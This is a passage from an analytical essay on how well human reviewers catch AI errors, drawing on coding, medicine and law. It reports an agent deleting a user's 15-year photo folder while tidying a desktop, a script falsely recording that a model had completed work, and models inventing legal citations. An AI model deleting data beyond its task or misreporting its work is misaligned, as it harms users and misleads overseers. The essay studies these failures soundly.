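| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, a general check could miss the agent's error. The program had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled items, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a sensible test such as entering a cancelled charge. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and expect a total of zero, or read the code closely enough to see that it subtracted nothing.

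The general checks in the second row made people feel they had verified something. One participant said that once the required checks and their own test cases had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another copied the instructions to the agent and told it to handle unusual cases. That participant was relying on the system under review to work out what could be wrong, which is the reviewer's main job. This can be reasonable, but the person has to understand what the agent tested and what it left out. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example didn't include mixed capitals, tested them, and saw the program fail.

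The last two rows show failures of recognition and repair rather than attention. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognise it, and in four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The hit rate, counting everyone who recognised a defect, including two who fixed one without a targeted test, was 32 of 71 (45%), slightly higher than the 39% who ended up with correct code.

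Successful participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task, and unsuccessful ones spent 5.8. The successful participants must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that slower checking catches more defects. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, longer than on the billing task, and all but one still missed the defect.

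Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs that a reviewer was about to miss something. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither gave a reliable sign. Typing was more informative. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Careful review apparently involves a lot of time without typing, so software that treats activity as a sign of attention would rate the participants who missed the defect as more attentive.

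Python beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

#### What the visible defects add

The visible defects have no comparable hit rate because participants could not hand in code that failed the checks, so they had to deal with every visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues say only that people readily identified these failures. The visible defects were also much cruder. In the class-times task, for instance, the program returned nothing instead of a list, which anyone who ran it could have seen without a failed check. The difference between the conditions therefore mixes the effect of a warning with the effect of a more obvious mistake. A cleaner design would plant the same defect for everyone and have the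 checks catch it for only half the participants.

Participants in the study fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success makes them less alert again.

This explanation rests on little data. Only six people were in the group with a task in between. The paper's overall percentages imply 14 fixed defects after a visible failure, one more than the total for these two groups, and one case noticeably changes the rate in a group of 11. More importantly, participants who met the hidden defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the effect of the failure had just worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Something else, perhaps chance or the order of the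 tasks, probably contributed.

The change between the two halves of the experiment is better supported. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the remaining tasks. They did not check more often, but more of their checks addressed something the task required, and they were better at recognising a defect when a result exposed it. One participant said that failing a task after feeling sure of all three had made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but participants also learned from the feedback that work they had approved a few minutes earlier was wrong, which ordinary reviewers rarely find out.

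It also made the experiment less like office work. Half of the code that passed the checks on the first attempt was defective, and by the second round participants had reason to expect this. At an error rate of one in fifty, a reviewer might go weeks without finding anything and would probably be less suspicious than these participants. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if something serious depended on the code.

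### Physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a similar experiment, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

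Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

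These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians with flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is a large drop from 90%, but they were still right in most of those cases. Some had caught the error, and others may never have looked at the advice.

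The trial shows convincingly that wrong AI advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among doctors trained to evaluate it. It can't show how much harm the errors did compared with having no AI, because every doctor had access to it. Part of the 14-point difference may come from losing the benefit of right advice. The trial also doesn't show how much a warning would help, because nobody received one.

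The trial's error rate was also far higher than in normal practice. Half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, and in a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the figure was 12 of 40. Researchers plant so many errors because they could not otherwise collect enough data from a few dozen busy doctors. A doctor who has caught one error has good reason to doubt the next recommendation, so doctors in such a trial may catch a larger share of errors than they would on a ward where errors are rare.

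A later trial included a warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, though no longer current. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and the light reflected their average.

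Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. This design measures the value of a warning better than the programming study does, because both groups faced the same errors and only one received a signal. The light is also the closest thing to a takeover trigger in these medical experiments, since it showed physicians which cases to reconsider.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points, which would hardly matter, to 13.9, about as many as physicians lost to the errors in the earlier trial. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues only together, so the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may account for some of the improvement. A traffic light can help only if it is red when the advice is wrong, which depends on how well the three models detect naturally occurring errors.

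### Errors that nobody planted

Some experiments use the AI's advice unaltered, including its mistakes. They show the errors more realistically and provide the best evidence that reviewers catch some of them.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of the cases, depending on the format.

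| Format of the advice | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Correct diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| List of five (first item) | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong advice (the hit rate) and below 10% of the correct advice (the false-alarm rate), without any warning about which cases to doubt. They did much better than the programmers. The scan gave them an independent source to check the advice against, and they had almost 14 years of medical experience on average.

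Doctors did badly with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues plausibly suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors choose from it instead of thinking of a sixth possibility. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, but this also removed many of the cases where the advice could have made a difference.

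Even for reviewers this good, the share of rejections that are justified depends on how often the diagnoses are wrong. In the experiment, one in five of the step-by-step diagnoses was wrong, and about two thirds of the radiologists' rejections were justified. If only one in fifty were wrong, and the radiologists rejected wrong and correct diagnoses at the same rates as before, only about one in seven rejections would be justified.

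A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis may be deferring to it, or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in 120 of them the doctor could not see its suggestions.

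The doctor's first diagnosis matched the system's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. So a large part of what looks like automation bias arose because the same misleading symptoms led both the doctor and the system to the wrong diagnosis. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so seeing the suggestion may have had no undue influence or a great deal.

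In the other 22 of the 51 consultations, the doctor gave a different first diagnosis despite seeing the wrong suggestion. Overall, the adjusted share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62% to 75% with access to the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and one of the three researchers works for the company that sells the assistant.

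The hidden suggestions show a limit of human review that has little to do with attention. A doctor is a good check on a model to the extent that they make different mistakes. If a patient with a rare disease has the textbook symptoms of a common one, both may settle on the common one, and the doctor will take the model's answer as confirmation. More vigilance would not help, because the doctor believes the answer is right.

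Reading the model's reasoning does not always help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which physicians answered again after seeing a model's answer, and once more after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, so the size of the effect is unclear. The results may differ from those for the radiologists because few physicians know enough about rare blood diseases to find the flaw in a plausible argument. Yet the physicians were much more likely to rate the biased responses negatively, so some of them seem to have sensed a problem that they could not correct.

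## How errors come to light in coding, law and medicine

In the experiments, researchers could count the missed errors because they had planted them or could look up the answers. At work nobody has a list of the errors, so one comes to light only when something contradicts it, such as a failed test, a law library that doesn't hold the cited case, or a patient who gets worse on the prescribed treatment.

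| | Coding | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual source of the signal | Compiler, tests, later users | Opposing lawyer or judge | Another clinician, a test result, the patient |
| Usual delay | Seconds for a failed test, days or months for what the tests miss | Days or longer after filing | Minutes to years |
| Errors it reveals best | Crashes, and wrong answers to tested inputs | Cases that do not exist | Statements that conflict with an earlier record |
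| Errors it tends to miss | Misunderstood requirements | Real cases that do not support the argument | Wrong diagnoses in patients who recover anyway |

### Tests that share the programmer's mistake

Programmers get the quickest signal of an error. A compiler or an automated test gives a result within seconds or minutes, usually before anyone depends on the program. But if the programmer misunderstands the task and bases the tests on the same misunderstanding, the program passes them despite the error.

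Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes two errors that tests missed in a personal assistant built on language models. In one case, a function looked for a registry file in three places, but on the machine that ran the assistant the file was somewhere else. The tests passed because the test files were where the function expected them. The function ran in a fallback mode for five days, and nobody read the log entry that recorded this. In the other case, 12 tests passed on text with a kind of heading that the real program never produced, while the user received three message windows instead of four.

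*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a login check written by the agent of Lovable, an AI tool that builds websites and apps. The agent had reversed the logic, so the check blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. The code was valid, and nothing in the build and publishing process caught the error. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A test that tried to open a private page without logging in would have failed at once, but someone had to think of writing it.

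### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu mainly examines how long such failures last and who finally notices them. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including a daily digest, and sends the results to its owner's messaging apps. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further automated checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents met Wu's three conditions: the failure reached the running system, every automated indicator stayed green for a time, and the operators completed a full report on the causes.

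| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating environment | 1 | Malformed text stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | The function that looked for its file in the wrong places |
| Error swallowed, or stripped of its cause | 5 | A digest failed for two days with the message "502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up quota |
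| Error turned into false content | 4 | An error message became a news analysis |
| Skipped step, or a diagnostic tool that could not see | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Wu puts the silence at 13 hours to 60 days, but the two ends of that range measure rather different things. In the 13-hour case, the agent had written "task complete" into a file that the system reserved for another purpose. From then on it answered every message with a code that the system deleted before sending, so the owner got no replies at all. (The paper also mentions a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, so 13 hours is not quite the minimum.)

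In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing. Wu elsewhere calls this a 60-day investigation, and the operators spent weeks testing and rejecting six explanations, so for much of that time they knew something was wrong but not what. Their diagnostic tools misled them because the operating system was blocking the tools as well as the backups, and the operators' software recorded the resulting empty output as normal.

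People noticed about 70% of the failures when something about the assistant's output seemed odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis from the day before. Unit tests caught almost none, though Wu points out that this is partly true by definition, because a failure that a test caught immediately never became a silent incident.

The reader in this case had also designed the system and knew what each message should contain. Wu concedes that the operator may have been unusually attentive. Someone receiving a similar digest from a system they did not build would probably notice less.

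Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. None would have done so fully, and two would have given a partial warning. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of failure. The checks that the operators added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again. So the automated checks in this system mostly covered kinds of failure that had already happened, and a person usually had to notice the first one.

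### Errors rewritten as plausible content

Wu coined the term "fail-plausible" for a failure in which the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In the clearest case, a malformed character in text the assistant had collected cut a request short, and the server responded with an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the channel that carried data, so the next step stored lines like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" among the material for the day's analysis. A language model used to find common themes in this material then wrote a confident piece about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The assistant sent it to the owner as a routine digest, and every test still passed. The most important fix was a single redirection that kept log messages out of the data.

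Here the model used a warning as material for an article, whereas the hallucinations that Kalai and colleagues explain start from a gap in the model's knowledge. An ordinary reader would look for mistakes in the article's reasoning or its facts about the industry, and would have no reason to suspect a fault in the software that produced it.

Two of the other three incidents were similar. A system alert ended up in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the owner to change a security setting on the computer. In another digest, the model announced the release of a software version that existed only in the project's own change log. The fourth incident fits the term less well because no language model invented anything. The model's part of a weekly review failed, and a simple script filled the gap with leftover headings and recorded that the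 model had done the work. The result looked good enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

All of this comes from one system on one computer over eight weeks. The two operators who classified the incidents were Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Nobody independent repeated the classification. The study is good evidence that failures of these kinds happen and can last for weeks, but its percentages are weak evidence about other systems.

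### Opponents who look up citations

Opposing counsel has a reason to look for errors in a legal brief. American judges decide cases partly on the authority of earlier decisions, so a lawyer supports each argument with citations, which the other side can look up. If a cited case does not exist, a failed search reveals the error nearly as clearly as a failed software test.

In the best-known incident, *Mata v. Avianca*, the plaintiff's lawyers in a personal injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT for their research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The errors came to light when the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two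 lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

The judge attached one of the invented opinions to his ruling, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days, but until then a lawyer who checked the citation in the standard way could have found it.

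The lawyers in *Mata* were not the only ones to stand by invented citations. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a mortgage appeal in which opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in a brief. The lawyer responsible called them formatting errors and cited more invented cases in reply. The papers eventually contained 23.

Opposing lawyers have a financial reason to look for errors in each other's filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that opposing counsel often find the cases AI has invented, and judges sometimes do. In Illinois, a court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that found their fake citations. Medicine and office work have few comparable rewards for finding someone else's error.

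### Real cases that say something else

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, maintains the most widely used record of such incidents. He includes a case if a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, but not if the other side merely alleged it. He also includes some judicial decisions in which AI use remains unconfirmed. The database held 712 cases in late December 2025 and 1,522 at the end of May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 cases by October, of which 1,264 were from 2026.

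Of the 2,203, 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from Pennsylvania. A lawyer cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff in a defamation case must identify the exact words at issue and where they came from. The decision contains no such rule.

Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five types, and explain in a companion article which of them a database lookup can reveal.

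| Error | What a checker needs in order to find it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A lookup |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | A lookup |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion, with official page numbers |
| The quotation differs from the original | The text of the opinion |
| The case does not support the argument | The text, and enough legal knowledge to judge it |

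The last type resembles the silent failures described earlier. The case exists under the name cited, so a busy opponent who looks it up may check no further. Lawyers also stretched precedents long before they had AI, so a reader who notices the stretch may take it for ordinary advocacy.

Language models are prone to this error because they rarely decline to answer. In each of 5,314 questions, Demir gave six general-purpose models a passage from a court opinion and asked them to choose the cited case's decision from a list. The correct answer to 1,670 of the questions was "none of these", but the models chose one of the listed decisions 38% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

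Checking also takes more work than it used to. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, none of them current now, and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% were fake in the earliest versions, 1.23% in the best version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1. But later versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so an experienced lawyer is less likely to recognize an error from memory. These figures understate the total number of errors because they include only those that a lookup can reveal.

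The arrangement works only if the other side checks, and if neither side does, only the court is left to catch errors. People without a lawyer often have no access to the commercial databases. They also accounted for more of the American cases than lawyers did, 160 compared with 114, when Pfefferkorn examined Charlotin's data in October 2025 for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*. A lawyer who relies on AI for their own brief can't be counted on to read the other side's closely either. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

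### Invented material in a judge's order

Courts can make the same mistakes. On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order against a state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and universities. The appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). The supposed plaintiffs included the Mississippi Library Association and a student union at Jackson State University (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

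The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. They knew who was suing the state, so they could easily see that the order named the wrong plaintiffs. The court then removed the order from the public docket and replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date and no explanation. The corrected version still cited a decision that does not exist, and the news outlet *Mississippi Today* publicly questioned that citation the same month.

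No other court acted until October 2026, 15 months after the first order, when the appeals court cancelled Wingate's later injunction and assigned the case to a different judge. It did so partly because of these errors and partly because of what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which then reached the docket by mistake without the usual review. The judge's staff therefore had a procedure for checking drafts and people able to carry it out, but this draft bypassed them.

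In this case a specific signal came quickly from the state's lawyers and from reporters. But they could only ask the judge to look again, whereas an operator who hears a drum alarm has a defined response to carry out. An outside signal leads to takeover only if the person who receives it accepts it or someone else can overrule them.

The Mississippi order is one of several. Charlotin's database also includes *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal from May 2026 in which both a lawyer and a judge apparently used AI. The papers contained an invented case, and the appeals court reversed the judgment. Such cases are worrying because the judge is the last person in a lawsuit who is supposed to check for these errors.

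### The patient's outcome as a signal

Doctors increasingly use AI to draft consultation notes, and the doctor's own review is a good first check because the doctor was in the room. Suppose a patient mentions that penicillin gives them a rash, and the draft says they have no allergies. A doctor who reads the draft that afternoon may well remember the conversation. But unless someone kept a recording, that memory is the only thing to compare the draft with, and it fades within days.

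Once the doctor signs the note, others rely on it as evidence. A colleague who sees the patient next year has no reason to doubt it and may copy the false statement about allergies into a new note, so two records agree. The mistake could still surface if an older record lists the allergy, if a pharmacist asks, or if the patient reads the note and objects. Otherwise the first signal may be an allergic reaction. If the draft leaves out allergies altogether, the note contains no false statement for anyone to contradict.

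Medicine has no close equivalent of the opposing lawyer. The patient has the strongest interest in finding a mistake, but may never see the note or may not understand it. Medical records are also confidential, so a reporter or an outside expert cannot look through them as they can through a court file.

The course of an illness often reveals a wrong diagnosis only late and ambiguously. Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 patients with the help of AI and 50 of the diagnoses are wrong. Within a month, 90% of the correctly diagnosed patients recover, but so do 80% of the misdiagnosed ones, because their illnesses pass without the right treatment.

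| | Wrong diagnosis | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Not recovered after a month | 10 | 95 |
| Recovered | 40 | 855 |

A doctor who reconsidered the diagnosis of every patient still ill after a month would review only 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the diagnoses reviewed would turn out to be wrong. The 40 misdiagnosed patients who recovered would look like successes, and the doctor might trust the system a little more because of them. With a disease that is fatal if untreated, the signal of a wrong diagnosis would be much stronger, but it would come too late for some of the patients.

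A biopsy or an operation can give a clearer answer, but doctors order these mainly when the result could change what they do. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order one. Cases where a doctor and an AI system make the same mistake, as they often did in the Spanish consultations, are therefore among the least likely to get an independent test.

The medical experiments described earlier cannot show how many of the doctors' mistakes someone would have caught on a ward, or how soon.

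### Why the records count only caught errors

Wang and colleagues selected 695 incidents from two public repositories that collect reports of AI failures in all fields. In each, an AI system failed someone who used or encountered it. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and involve systems ranging from chatbots to agents that act on their own. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people.

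Most of these, 114, involved a person at every step. Wang and colleagues say that the error was typically in a finished product that looked correct. For example, a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000 contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. The other 38 involved agents that did most of the work between human checks, such as the one that wrote the reversed login check.

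Wang and colleagues also recorded 38 incidents in which users could not see what the system was doing. Some of these may be among the 152. In one of the 38, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

In this classification, "undetected" means detected late. All 152 errors are in a repository because somebody eventually reported them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failures organisations catch internally, or that nobody notices, rarely appear there. The law librarian who wrote UNC Law Library's account had the same impression of the court cases, that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

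This makes the totals too low and also distorts the proportions, because some errors are easier to catch than others. If lawyers filed 100 invented cases and 300 misrepresented ones in a year, and opponents or judges caught 80% of the invented cases and 20% of the misrepresented ones, the record would contain 80 invented cases and 60 misrepresented ones, even though misrepresented ones were three times as common. Charlotin's 42% could be distorted in this way, and if so, it is probably too low.

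The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms behind the American lawyers' cases were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms may well check less because they have fewer people to do it, but large firms with staff who check citations may also catch their errors before filing, so no court sees them. Lee (2026) warns against making such comparisons from the British data in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, where people without a lawyer make up 64% of the entries. The tracker also includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all of its 100 entries are confirmed AI errors.

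Rising totals are also hard to interpret, because more people use AI, more opponents know to look for fake citations, and judges write about them more often. Some cases are also recorded late. Charlotin's database held 712 cases just before 2026 began. By October 2026 it held 2,203, of which 939 dated from before 2026, so more than 200 older cases must have been added during the year. The count would level off if Charlotin stopped adding cases, even if lawyers kept filing fake citations. By December 2025 he was adding five or six a day, and he told Bloomberg Government that it was starting to feel like too much.

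Delays also look shorter than they are. Wu's collection covers eight weeks and includes only failures whose causes the operators had already worked out. A fault that began in May and went unnoticed until December could not be in it. The 60-day delay is the longest that had ended by then, and the system may still contain a fault that has gone unnoticed for longer.

Researchers can estimate some of the incidents missing from one repository by comparing it with another. In a small test of the two repositories, Wang and colleagues took 20 incidents from one and 16 from the other, all with the word "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. If the repositories collected incidents independently, the second would contain about 30% of all such incidents, since it contained 6 of the 20 from the first. The total would then be roughly 53, with about 23 in neither repository. The true number is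 probably higher, because both repositories rely on news reports and tend to include the same prominent stories. The estimate also excludes errors that nobody notices, because they have no chance of entering any repository.

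## What a manual fallback is worth when nobody knows it is needed

Most organisations that use AI don't know which of its results are wrong, but many still employ people who could do the same work by hand. How well those people protect against errors depends on how they choose which results to redo, and a short calculation shows how much that choice matters.

### A model of takeover

Suppose an AI system produces a result for every item of work, and a person either accepts it or does the item by hand.

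| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Share of AI results that are wrong (the base rate) | 4% |
| d | Share of wrong results that prompt a takeover (the hit rate) | varies |
| a | Share of correct results that prompt a takeover (the false-alarm rate) | varies |
| h1 | How often people get an item wrong when the AI also got it wrong | 25% |
| h0 | How often people get an item wrong when the AI got it right | 5% |
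| L | Loss from each wrong result | 100 |
| c | Cost of doing an item by hand | 2 |

If the AI's result was wrong, a takeover saves L, provided the person gets the item right. If the AI's result was correct, a takeover can't save anything, and it adds an error whenever the person gets the item wrong. Either way the work costs c. Compared with accepting everything, the average gain per item is therefore

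f·d·(1 − h1)·L − (1 − f)·a·h0·L − c·[f·d + (1 − f)·a]

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used a similar expected-value calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting a failure. They weighted each one's misses and false alarms by their consequences and by how often failures occur.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 items, of which the AI gets 40 wrong. The last column shows the result if people make no errors on those 40 items (h1 = 0).

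| What people do by hand | Items | Wrong results left | Net gain | Net gain if h1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 58 | −3,800 | −2,800 |
| 80 items picked at random | 80 | 41.4 | −304 | −224 |
| Flagged items, d = 0.8 and a = 0.05 | 80 | 18.4 | +2,000 | +2,800 |
| Flagged items, d = 0.3 and a = 0.05 | 60 | 33.4 | +540 | +840 |

In the third and fourth rows, the same people do the same number of items by hand. Picking items at random loses 304, and picking them with a good warning gains 2,000, or 2.0 for each item the AI handled. Even the weak warning in the last row, which misses 70% of the errors, is worth 0.54 per item.

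### Takeover without a signal

Without a signal, people take over wrong and correct results equally often, so d and a are the same number, q. The formula then shortens to

q·[(f − h)·L − c]

where h = f·h1 + (1 − f)·h0 is the share of all items that people would get wrong by hand. In the example h is 5.8%, so each item switched to a person loses (0.04 − 0.058) × 100 − 2 = −3.8.

People's overall error rate matters here, and their skill on the AI's hard cases hardly affects it. If people who never fail on those cases did everything by hand, they would avoid all 40 of the AI's errors but get 5% of the other 960 items wrong, making 48 new errors. Each item switched to manual work still loses 2.8.

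Blind takeover is therefore worthwhile only if people beat the AI on average by enough to cover the cost of their work. If they do, it is worthwhile for every item, because q only multiplies the result, and the organisation should not be using the AI for this work at all. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, a 2026 paper on training software to pass difficult cases to an expert, similarly treats random hand-over as its baseline. As the share of cases handed over grows, expected accuracy moves in a straight line from the AI's level to the expert's, so it is highest when either the AI or the expert handles every case.

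*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Human review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c/L.

Higher stakes do not make blind takeover worthwhile if people make more mistakes than the AI, because each extra mistake also does more damage. This can change if people take more care when the stakes are high, which lowers h, or if their mistakes do less damage than the AI's. In the example, a human error would have to do no more than about 34% as much damage as an AI error for blind takeover to break even.

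The formula counts only the item itself. It leaves out anything an organisation learns about the AI by redoing some of its work, although that learning is the usual reason for taking samples.

### How much warning is enough

In the example, doing an item by hand is worthwhile if the chance that the AI got it wrong is above 8.75%. (In general, the threshold is (c/L + h0) ÷ (1 − h1 + h0).) Only 4% of all items are wrong, so doing a randomly chosen item by hand isn't worthwhile. A warning helps by raising the share of wrong items among those people redo. It reaches the threshold if it flags wrong results about 2.3 times as often as correct ones.

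Such a signal can be as simple as knowing which kinds of task the AI often gets wrong. Suppose a firm knows that one kind of task makes up a tenth of its work and that the AI gets 22% of those tasks wrong, against 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 4%, but doing all the error-prone tasks by hand gains about 1.06 per item, averaged across all the work, even though the firm doesn't know which individual results are wrong. The firm needs reliable error rates for each kind of task, and an organisation that rarely finds its errors will struggle to get them.

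The more accurate the AI is, the more accurate a warning must be to pay for itself. If the AI gets only 4 items in 1,000 wrong and nothing else changes, a warning with a 5% false-alarm rate loses money even if it catches every error. People spend 108 redoing about 54 items, and they repair 3 errors but introduce about 2.5 new ones.

The formula also leaves out the effort of producing the signal. If a person produces it by reading every result, the reading must take less effort than the signal is worth. The good warning in the example is worth 2.0 per item, equal to the effort of doing an item by hand, so reading a result must take less effort than redoing the work. The weak warning, from a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors, is worth 0.54, so the review is worthwhile only if reading takes less than about a quarter of the effort of doing the job.

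Skill and warning multiply each other, since the hit rate d and the human success rate 1 − h1 appear in the same term. Training that brings h1 down from 25% to zero is worth 800 per 1,000 items with the good warning, 300 with the weak one, and nothing if nobody ever takes over. A warning is equally useless to people who can't do the work. In the example, even the good one loses money if people solve fewer than one in eight of the items the AI got wrong. (Skilled people may also notice more errors, which would raise d itself, but that is a separate question.)

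*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, where AI would flag suspicious payments for staff to correct. The simulation first assumed that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When either rate fell to 60% with the other unchanged, 17 jurisdictions reached their target through AI-flagged review alone, compared with 21 when either rose to 100%. The result was the same whichever rate changed, partly because of how the simulation was built. The simulation also assumed that the AI could not detect some types of error, even when it flagged all the detectable ones.

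### Whether people can solve what the AI cannot

The example assumes that people get three quarters of the AI's failures right. The available measurements are much less favourable.

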